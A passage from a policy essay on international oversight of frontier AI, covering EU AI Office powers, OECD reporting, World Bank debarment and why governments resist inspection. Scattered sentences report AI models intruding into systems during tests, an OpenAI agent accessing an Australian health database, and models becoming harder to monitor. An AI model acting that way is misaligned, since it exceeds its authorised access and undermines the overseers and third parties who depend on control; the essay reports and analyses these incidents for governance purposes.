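The ECB's handling of a late cyberattack report is the closest precedent for AI. In 2019 large banks had to report a major cyberattack directly to the ECB within two hours of identifying it, so no government had to decide whether to pass the news on. The Spanish bank Abanca missed that deadline after an attack in February, and the ECB later fined it €3.1 million. Since January 2025 an EU law on digital resilience has given banks four hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours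 after becoming aware of it. Reports now go first to the national authority, which must forward them to the ECB immediately.

One German public bank, Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, argued in court that it was safe enough for German supervision alone. It lost its final appeal in May 2019. Within weeks, a change in EU banking law exempted it and several similar German banks, which removed it from the ECB's supervision. A direct regulator can resist pressure from a company or a government in an individual case, but the governments that wrote its rules can still change them.

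Direct supervision should also reduce favouritism, and there is good evidence for this from American banking. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn, and found that federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often as state supervisors did. State officials may have been protecting local jobs and lending, much as a national AI regulator might protect a company whose success its government sees as a national interest. The comparison is imperfect because both sets of examiners worked within one country.

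### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

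The EU's AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face one of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

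A regulation in force since 10 August allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train for them.

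The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, and the developer can object to the choice. When the Commission assesses the experts' independence, it considers any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. If a case may lead to a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case, based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the law. It has five years from the violation to impose a fine, though its investigative steps can interrupt that period.

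These powers are much stronger than METR's voluntary access to Anthropic. They also avoid some of the difficulty of inspecting companies abroad, because a developer in California can give evaluators in Brussels access over the internet. But remote access reveals little about undeclared models or data centres, which an on-site inspector might find.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned "nudification" apps from December 2026. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted that the delay, as originally proposed, did not directly affect those powers.

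The AI Office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. Only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The EU's direct powers over developers did not depend on these notifications and started on schedule.

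### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Another set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Companies must answer, but the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine them for not replying.

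In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the proposal to certify states instead of companies.

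The same month, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions by their models. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The office later asked for more. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

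By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case. It told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, but Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has announced no fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under the new powers. Four months is too short to judge whether these powers work, but the Commission has already used them to demand more information than the companies had volunteered.

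The AI Office may also have too few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even a larger staff would depend on developers for much of its information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

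### American and Chinese developers

Since the Act covers foreign developers that sell in Europe, a provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps its documents and answers the AI Office. The Commission can write to OpenAI without American permission. If OpenAI refused to answer or pay a fine, the Commission could pursue its European subsidiaries and income, and eventually order its models off the market.

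The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but its models in Europe still have to comply with the Act.

Chinese developers could be harder to reach, especially those with no European office and little European revenue. In January 2025 the companies behind DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's published weights. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first safety requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name them, so it is not clear whether any were Chinese.

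### Is the AI Act enough?

Virkkunen assured Reuters that the Act is sufficient, and on paper that claim has fairly strong support. The Commission can enforce binding rules, get access to models and impose large fines, and the leading American developers want to keep the European market. A new global agency would need years to gain as much leverage.

The main legal objection is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might treat the intrusions as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The exemption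 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase refers to planned trials, not accidents. The Commission's argument is probably easier to win if the model was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test. If it was not, a court could well side with the developer.

Other critics want stricter enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders in November, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. They also asked the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed (Uuk).

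Virkkunen does not seem to think the Act is enough either. She is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. A European order can protect European customers and sometimes change a developer's practice everywhere, but it cannot stop a company willing to give up European sales from carrying out a dangerous training run in Nevada.

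### Voluntary reports to the OECD

Developers also report directly to an international organization under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. Companies send their reports to the OECD without going through a national regulator, and the OECD publishes them.

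Twenty organizations filed in the first round. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. The questionnaire covers seven subjects:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency
- governance and incident management
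- labelling AI-made content
- safety research
- wider human and global interests

Nobody audits the reports that companies submit to the OECD, and the OECD cannot punish a company for filing a false report or none at all. A company can describe its testing in general terms without disclosing the results, and most answers are free text, which makes them hard to compare.

An OECD study of the twenty reports, published in September 2025, found that organizations tested for risks in a range of ways, including having their own staff and outside experts attack their systems. Methods for marking AI-made content were less developed and used mostly by large technology companies. Openness about training data also varied. The study is a useful survey of what companies say they do, but these companies chose to take part and are probably more careful than those that didn't.

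The OECD's reporting exercise was cheap and quick, and rival companies accepted a common form. Governments could make the form compulsory, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and let an agency check a sample of the answers. Without those changes, the exercise is a poor substitute for regulation. When the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were inadequate, it could demand more, whereas the OECD would have had to accept them.

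### What a global agency could copy

Much of the EU's power comes from a legal order that no global organization has. An EU regulation becomes law in every member state without a vote in any national parliament, which avoids gaps like those in the 27 countries without a chemical weapons law. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's own courts, whose interpretation of EU law binds national judges. If a company does not pay a Commission fine, national authorities must enforce it after checking only that the document is genuine. European countries built this system over decades, and the United States and China seem unlikely to accept it for their leading developers. Developers also want to reach the EU's roughly 450 million consumers, while a new agency could keep them out of only the markets that its members agreed to close.

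A narrower treaty could still create some of these powers. Seabed mining has the best precedent, since the International Seabed Authority has around 170 members, including China. It can fine mining companies that break their contracts with it. Member states must enforce decisions of the Seabed Disputes Chamber as they would judgments of their own highest courts. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to sign a contract with the agency before a large training run, and require members to enforce the agency's decisions. The seabed system is largely untested because commercial mining has not begun, and The Metals Company's application to the United States shows that a company may try to avoid it.

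Other features need no special legal order once governments have agreed to direct reporting and access. An agency could set a deadline for incident reports, as the ECB did, and use mixed teams of national and international staff. It could test models remotely under rules like the Commission's, with limits on experts' ties to developers. Remote testing would give foreign staff fewer chances to see unrelated secrets than a long visit, though access to weights would still be dangerous.

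The political bargain would be the hardest part to copy. European governments accepted Euratom's inspectors when they needed uranium, and the ECB's when they needed a way to rescue banks. Most countries might accept direct AI regulation in return for access to advanced models and chips. The United States and China already have their own, so the most valuable thing an agency could offer either of them is reliable evidence about what the other's developers are doing.

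## How the World Bank punishes companies directly

The World Bank, which belongs to 189 countries, lends governments money for roads, power lines and hospitals, and the governments hire companies to do the work. If the Bank finds that a company committed fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction on such a project, it can debar the company, which means excluding it from new contracts that the Bank finances. The Bank does not need approval from a court or the company's home state to do this, but it cannot fine the company or send its managers to prison.

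The Bank still needs the borrowing government's help, because the government usually signs the contracts with companies. In the loan agreement, the government promises to follow the Bank's purchasing rules and not to hire debarred companies. Companies accept the rules when they bid, including the Bank's right to inspect their project accounts.

### From a complaint to release

Suppose a company wins a contract for school computers by forging its record of past work, and a losing bidder complains to the Integrity Vice Presidency, the Bank's investigation unit. The unit might not open an investigation. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) reports that it received 4,268 complaints in the year to June 2025 and opened 65 investigations of outside parties.

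If the investigators find enough evidence, they send the case to a separate Bank official, the suspension and debarment officer. According to *Two Systems, Two Types of Risk* by Howard, Lee and Roberts, the officer asks whether the evidence supports a reasonable belief that the company "more likely than not" did what the investigators allege. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence meets it, the officer sends the company a notice recommending a sanction. If that sanction is at least six months' debarment, the company normally cannot win new contracts while the case continues.

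The company can reply in writing. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* (2025) counts 195 such replies since mid-2006. The officer reduced the recommended sanction after 40 of them and dropped the case after 4. The company can also appeal within 90 days to the Sanctions Board, which reviews the whole case from the beginning. Appeals have taken about ten months on average over the past decade. If the company does not appeal, the recommended sanction takes effect.

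World Bank (2024) guidelines set the usual starting point at three years' debarment with conditional release, which means a company stays debarred for at least three years, and after that until it meets the Bank's conditions. One company on the Bank's public list had to address the causes of its misconduct and run a compliance programme that satisfied the Bank. Another, Sego Ventures Nigeria, could have returned in June 2013 but stayed on the list because it had not met its conditions. Milder sanctions include a reprimand, repayment, and conditional non-debarment, under which a company can keep bidding as long as it carries out agreed reforms.

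Many companies settle instead. GenKey, a biometrics company, accepted an 18-month debarment in 2025. According to allAfrica's *World Bank Group Debars GenKey Solutions B.V.*, the Bank shortened the period because GenKey had cooperated, accepted responsibility, already had a compliance programme, and promised not to seek new Bank-financed contracts in the meantime. Noerr's *Bidder Beware* explains that the Bank's general counsel must clear every settlement, and that a sanction can extend to a company's affiliates and successors. So a debarred owner cannot escape the sanction simply by registering a new company.

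The World Bank sanctioned 850 parties on public projects between mid-2006 and mid-2025. Of these, 425 did not contest the officer's recommendation, 263 settled, and the board sanctioned only 162. In the latest year, the Bank debarred 28 companies and individuals, all with conditional release, for minimum periods ranging from 15 months to almost five and a half years. The board decided two cases that year and cleared all three accused parties. This suggests that an appeal is more than a formality, though two cases are too few to show that the officer is often wrong.

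### The 2010 agreement between development banks

Until 2010, a company that the World Bank had debarred could usually still work for the Asian or African Development Bank. The World Bank wanted a joint board to hear every bank's cases, but Fromageau (2016) explains in *Cross Debarment* that the other banks worried about losing control of their own sanctions and weakening their legal immunity. Five banks instead agreed to enforce each other's decisions: the World Bank, the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

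Under the World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions*, the other banks enforce a debarment if it meets six conditions:

- It punishes fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion.
- The bank that imposed it has made it public.
- It lasts more than a year.
- The bank imposed it after the agreement took effect for that bank.
- No more than ten years had passed since the misconduct.
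- The bank did not simply adopt a decision by a national or other international authority.

The banks do not hear the case again. Each had to confirm that it separates investigators from decision-makers, lets the accused respond, and uses the same standard of proof as the others. The one-year threshold keeps companies with minor violations from losing all five banks' business at once, and encourages accused companies to cooperate in the hope of a shorter penalty. A bank can refuse to enforce a particular debarment for legal or institutional reasons, but Fromageau found that none had done so by 2016.

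In the year to June 2025, the World Bank enforced 20 debarments imposed by other banks and notified those banks of 26 of its own, according to Mayer Brown.

### SNC-Lavalin and the Padma Bridge

The largest case began with a contract worth about $50 million to supervise construction of a bridge over the Padma River in Bangladesh. Investigators concluded that executives of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering group, had conspired with Bangladeshi officials to pay bribes for the contract. The Wire's *Did a Canada Court Really Clear Bangladesh Officials of Corruption* describes a notepad on which one of the company's staff wrote "4% Min" and "1% Secretary" after meeting officials in 2011. A panel advising the Bank took these notes to refer to planned bribes.

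In April 2013 the World Bank (2013) announced a settlement that debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc. and over 100 affiliates for ten years, the longest debarment any company had accepted in a settlement with the Bank. SNC-Lavalin Inc. was the subsidiary responsible for more than 60% of the group's business. The settlement also covered misconduct on a project in Cambodia. The debarment could be shortened to eight years if the companies met every condition. The rest of the group could keep bidding, but would face debarment if it broke the agreement.

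By Fromageau's count, the other four banks enforced the decision against all 197 companies. That makes 788 cross-debarments, about two-thirds of the total the five banks recorded that year. Annual totals can therefore depend more on the structure of one large group than on the amount of corruption.

The settlement included no fine. SNC-Lavalin (2013) told investors that the affected subsidiaries' projects financed by the five banks brought in only about 1% of the group's annual revenue. Even so, the company spent eight years satisfying the Bank and a monitor. SNC-Lavalin (2021) announced its release in April 2021 and listed its reforms, including a chief integrity officer who reports to the board, checks on all business partners, and a team to investigate violations.

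The Bank could exclude SNC-Lavalin without waiting for Canada, which was more reluctant to do so. The company also faced Canadian charges over its work in Libya, and a conviction could have barred it from federal contracts for ten years. Canada's ethics commissioner found in 2019 that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had improperly pressed the attorney general to let the company avoid a trial. Trudeau said he was protecting jobs. A subsidiary later pleaded guilty to fraud, but the company was not barred from federal contracts.

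### Deterrence, reform and small firms

Nobody knows how much debarment reduces fraud. Fromageau says the effect of cross-debarment is hard to measure and "without a doubt significant", but gives no evidence that companies now cheat less. Complaints to the investigators fell from 4,984 to 4,268 in the latest year, which could mean that people committed less fraud or that they reported less of it.

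The evidence that debarment makes companies reform is better, since the Bank checks their compliance programmes before releasing them. It released 18 parties in the year to June 2025, while its compliance office was working with 101. But Mayer Brown reports that only 39% of the parties the Sanctions Board has ever sanctioned have regained eligibility. Some of the rest are still serving their minimum period, and others may have found different customers or gone out of business. SNC-Lavalin began its reforms in 2012, before the settlement, and was also under pressure from Canadian prosecutors and from the Canadian government as a customer, so its reforms were not due to the Bank alone.

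Small firms probably receive most of the sanctions, though the Bank doesn't publish the size of the companies it punishes. In 20 of the 28 latest debarments, the company or person came from the project's country, so most were probably local contractors. That may be because most bidders are local. But a large group can also more easily pay for lawyers and a compliance department, and can limit the damage to one subsidiary. For example, the Indian consulting unit of IQVIA, an American health-data company, received a conditional non-debarment for fraud that year. It paid $200,000 in restitution and kept the right to bid.

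### Immunity and due process

A company that thinks the Bank has treated it unfairly has almost no recourse outside the Bank. National courts generally cannot review a debarment, because the Bank's founding treaty and members' laws give it immunity. In the criminal case over the Padma Bridge, the accused wanted Bank records to challenge the wiretaps against them. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously ruled in 2016 that the Bank did not have to produce them, as CTV News' *World Bank won't have to hand over documents in Canadian corruption case* reported. Steptoe notes that the ruling also protected the Bank's investigators from having to testify.

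The trial judge excluded the wiretaps anyway, because the police had relied on rumour to get permission for them, and in 2017 the court acquitted two former executives and a businessman. The acquittals do not prove that the Bank was wrong. As The Wire points out, the Bank was judging the company rather than the three men, could use evidence that a criminal court could not, and needed less proof. SNC-Lavalin had also accepted its sanction. Still, a company can lose years of contracts on evidence that would not convict anyone, and no outside judge can check how the Bank obtained it.

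The Bank has improved its procedure since it began debarring companies in the late 1990s. Different officials now investigate and decide cases, and the Bank publishes full decisions and appoints only outsiders to the Sanctions Board. One current member is also president of the International Monetary Fund's staff tribunal, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026). The accused still might not see all the evidence. New rules for the Bank's guarantee arm, issued in December 2025, include a procedure for requests to withhold some of it.

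An AI agency would need the same separation of roles and an outside appeal board from the start, especially if the agency had immunity. The agency should also copy the Bank's offence of obstruction, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own tests. If it could exclude a developer for destroying test logs, the developer would gain less by destroying them. The Bank debarred Grand Motors, a company in Azerbaijan, for at least two years and eight months for obstruction alone.

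### What an AI agency could withhold

Debarment works because the Bank controls money that companies want, and because borrowing governments have promised to respect its list of debarred companies. An AI agency would start with no such money, but it could ask governments to give it control of one of five other things.

| What a developer could lose | Who controls it today | Would a leading developer miss it? |
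|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip designers, factories mainly in Taiwan, and governments that license exports | Yes, as soon as it needed to expand |
| Shared public computing | Governments and research bodies | Hardly, since it owns or rents far more |
| Public contracts | Each government | Somewhat, and more if contractors also had to drop it |
| Safety certification | Private auditors, mostly under voluntary standards | Only if customers or governments required it |
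| Insurance | Private insurers | Only if the law required it |

Chips are the most powerful of these. Even Google, which designs its own, depends on Taiwanese factories to make them. But a ban on new chips would work slowly, because a developer could keep training for years on the chips it already had. It would also affect Chinese developers less, because American export controls already restrict their access to chips and they can buy some from Huawei.

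Cloud companies could cut off a developer's access to rented chips much faster, but they have conflicts of interest. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. If they agreed among themselves to refuse service to a competing developer, they could break competition law, so governments would have to require them to do it.

An AI agency that relied on denying companies access to public computing would mostly punish small developers, just as the World Bank probably mostly punishes small companies. The European Union plans several sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Access to them would be valuable to universities and start-ups, but OpenAI would not change a training plan to keep it, and the greatest risks come from the largest developers.

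Losing one government contract would cost a leading developer little. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million. Even if paid in a single year, that would be about 1% of the company's annualized revenue, which passed $20 billion in 2025. SNC-Lavalin earned roughly the same share from the development banks. Anthropic risked its own Pentagon agreement rather than drop two restrictions on military use. A blacklist shared by many governments would have more effect, particularly if it also covered what their contractors buy.

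Mayer Brown notes that a World Bank debarment can cause a company trouble with lenders, business partners and potential acquirers, even outside Bank projects. Certification by an AI agency could have a similarly wide effect without a large budget, because a bank or hospital might drop a developer that had lost its safety certificate even if no law required it to. That would happen only if customers trusted the certificate, so governments could help by requiring one for AI used in hospitals, banks and their own offices.

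The threat of losing insurance is weaker for now. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers would not provide enough cover. A company that already expects to pay claims itself has little to fear from losing its policy. If governments made insurance compulsory for large training runs, as they do for oil tankers, an insurer's refusal could stop a run. But a state could still insure a developer that private insurers had rejected.

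The agency could work without owning any of these things if governments promised in a treaty to enforce its list of excluded developers through export licences, purchasing rules and conditions on data centres, much as borrowers enforce the Bank's list. This would punish only the offending company, unlike a trade ban on its whole country. The treaty could copy the 2010 agreement's shared definitions of offences, published decisions and minimum length for exclusions. The agreement's opt-out would be riskier for AI than for construction, because a government whose army used an excluded developer's model would have a strong reason to invoke it.

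## Why governments resist international oversight of their leading AI companies

Every method described so far depends on cooperation from the governments that have authority over the leading developers. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not cooperate. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international standards. The American government is therefore resisting oversight that its leading developers say they want, at least in public.

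### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, which can study risks but has no power over companies. Kratsios warned the Council in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

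The same government has freely used its own power over developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States also made a narrow deal with China, its main rival, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

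### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to introduce strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

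Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but he announced no way to enforce it. The reports go to the company's own board, so the accord gives no government or agency any of the five powers over a company. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

Ten days later, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If this requirement becomes enforceable, American officials will have information they could share with an international agency.

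### The block on British testing

Leading laboratories had voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, so the restriction may have begun some weeks earlier.

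An unnamed official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. That is a sensible precaution with a model that can find unknown software flaws, but the official also gave the broader reason that "they're American companies".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Like the Telegraph, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether American officials had finished securing their systems or gave way to an ally. The block had worked without a new law, so the White House could easily bring it back.

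### Six possible motives

**Military advantage** explains the block on British testing well. A government that sees a new model first can fix weaknesses in its own systems, and perhaps exploit those in other countries' systems, before others can. This is a good reason to delay outside testing or exempt military work, but not to keep inspectors away from a developer's civilian safety records.

**Trade secrets and espionage** are a real concern because inspectors could expose confidential information, but models could also be stolen without inspections. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. A government that cared mainly about theft would first make developers improve their security.

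**Economic gain** matters a great deal to Trump, who expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Inspection would be cheap for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres. Delays would cost them more, but the US government has been willing to impose delays when the decision is its own. European governments have also protected their developers. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead of binding rules for the most general AI models, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies.

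**Distrust of rivals' compliance** is reasonable, since a secret Chinese project could overtake American companies that obeyed the rules. But that risk is a reason to demand strict inspections in China, which the United States has not done.

Constitutional limits are the weakest explanation. Congress addressed them for chemical plants in 1998 by providing for warrants, and it could do the same for data centres.

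**Objection to international authority** is the explanation that best fits the American record. The United States voted against a scientific panel that had no power to inspect anyone, yet it made an agreement directly with China. Better protection for secrets would not overcome this objection, but an agreement among a few governments might, if it gave the UN no power.

### China's organization and its own developers

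China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backed discussions on an international AI institution within the UN framework. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called for technology companies to accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

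In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. China said its purpose was to share technology, help poorer countries and coordinate rules and standards. The proposal did not include international inspections of companies. It would give China influence over standards and goodwill among countries that want access to AI, without opening Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors.

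China regulates its AI developers more formally than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess their security and register their algorithms with the authorities. Much of the testing concerns political content. The rules exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they might not cover a model that breaks out during internal testing. In September 2026, China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated its risk classification and recommended countermeasures, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

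China's objection is therefore narrower than America's. China accepts international institutions but wants governments to control them and to supervise their own companies. Russia's position is similar. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Security Council meeting, the Russian envoy argued that each state should decide on its own controls and that talks should remain between governments.

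### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get all these governments into one agreement. At the UN in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham pledged to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue common safety standards, as Butcher reported. In a 30 November statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and proposed that it cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

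The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a better place to seek their agreement than a group of willing countries. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block anything resembling an inspection. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain would be asking other countries for independent checks before it had a dedicated law requiring them at home.

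### Who stayed out of the September Call

Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September Call, which asked UN members to explore creating a new institution. All six countries belong to the G20.

Trump's speech is enough to explain the American absence. China has not given a clear reason. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes the country as open to international oversight within the UN framework, so China may have objected to joining a text written by others, or to mandatory testing. Britain was probably absent because it was already planning its own agreement. Japan and India have given no widely reported reason.

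France stayed out even though it supports global rules. Its foreign minister chaired the Security Council meeting and urged countries to build a global system for governing AI. But President Emmanuel Macron also wants France to compete at the frontier. In Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he argues that every region should have its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses. He also proposed that countries pool money and compute to build open models, according to the Korean outlet iNews24.

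The European Union, which backed the Call, gives up little by supporting inspections, because its AI Office already has power over European developers such as Mistral. But the Commission would probably resist a global agency that could overrule its decisions.

Countries without frontier developers have even less to lose, and some have already suffered harm. Australia, which signed the Call, disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. These countries also want to use the technology, so they do not all favour strict rules. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that both too much and too little regulation would be a mistake.

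### When a government would accept inspection

A simple model with invented numbers shows why two governments might both refuse inspections that would benefit them both. Suppose states A and B each have leading developers. Each state gains 3 points if inspectors check the other's companies, because it learns what its rival is doing and is less likely to suffer from an accident there. Each loses a net 2 points if it admits inspectors to its own companies, because the harm from delays and leaked secrets outweighs the benefit of safer companies at home. Each cell lists A's result first.

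| | B accepts inspection | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts inspection** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both governments accept oversight, each gets 3 − 2 = 1. But whatever B does, A does better by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 3 by refusing and 1 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 0 by refusing and −2 by accepting. B faces the same choice, so both refuse and each gets 0.

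Under a **reciprocal** treaty, which allows inspections only while both states accept them, each state gets 1 if both accept and 0 otherwise. A state that accepts alone no longer gets −2, and one that refuses alone no longer gets 3, so neither state can lose by accepting.

That works only if both states comply. A state could admit inspectors to its declared sites and train a dangerous model elsewhere. Suppose a state that cheats gets a payoff of 3 if it escapes detection and 0 if inspectors catch it, because the treaty then collapses. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, while complying is worth 1. So a state does better by cheating if the chance of detection is below two-thirds.

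Better verification also reduces how much trust a government needs. If inspectors never caught cheating, A should accept only if it thought the chance of B cheating was below one-third. If they caught two-thirds of cheating, A could accept as long as it thought that chance was below 60%. Inspectors could probably reach that detection rate for a frontier-scale run at a declared data centre, but not for smaller runs or secret data centres.

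A state that believes it is ahead may refuse mutual inspection even if it trusts its rival. If inspections reduce A's payoff by 4 points because it has more secrets to lose, its payoff from mutual inspection is 3 − 4 = −1. Trump reasoned similarly about cooperating with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Managed access could reduce that loss. A serious accident in China could also make inspections there worth more to the United States.

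A country with no frontier developers has none to protect from inspection, so it gains from any inspection abroad. Britain is close to this position because its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

### Inspections that governments wanted

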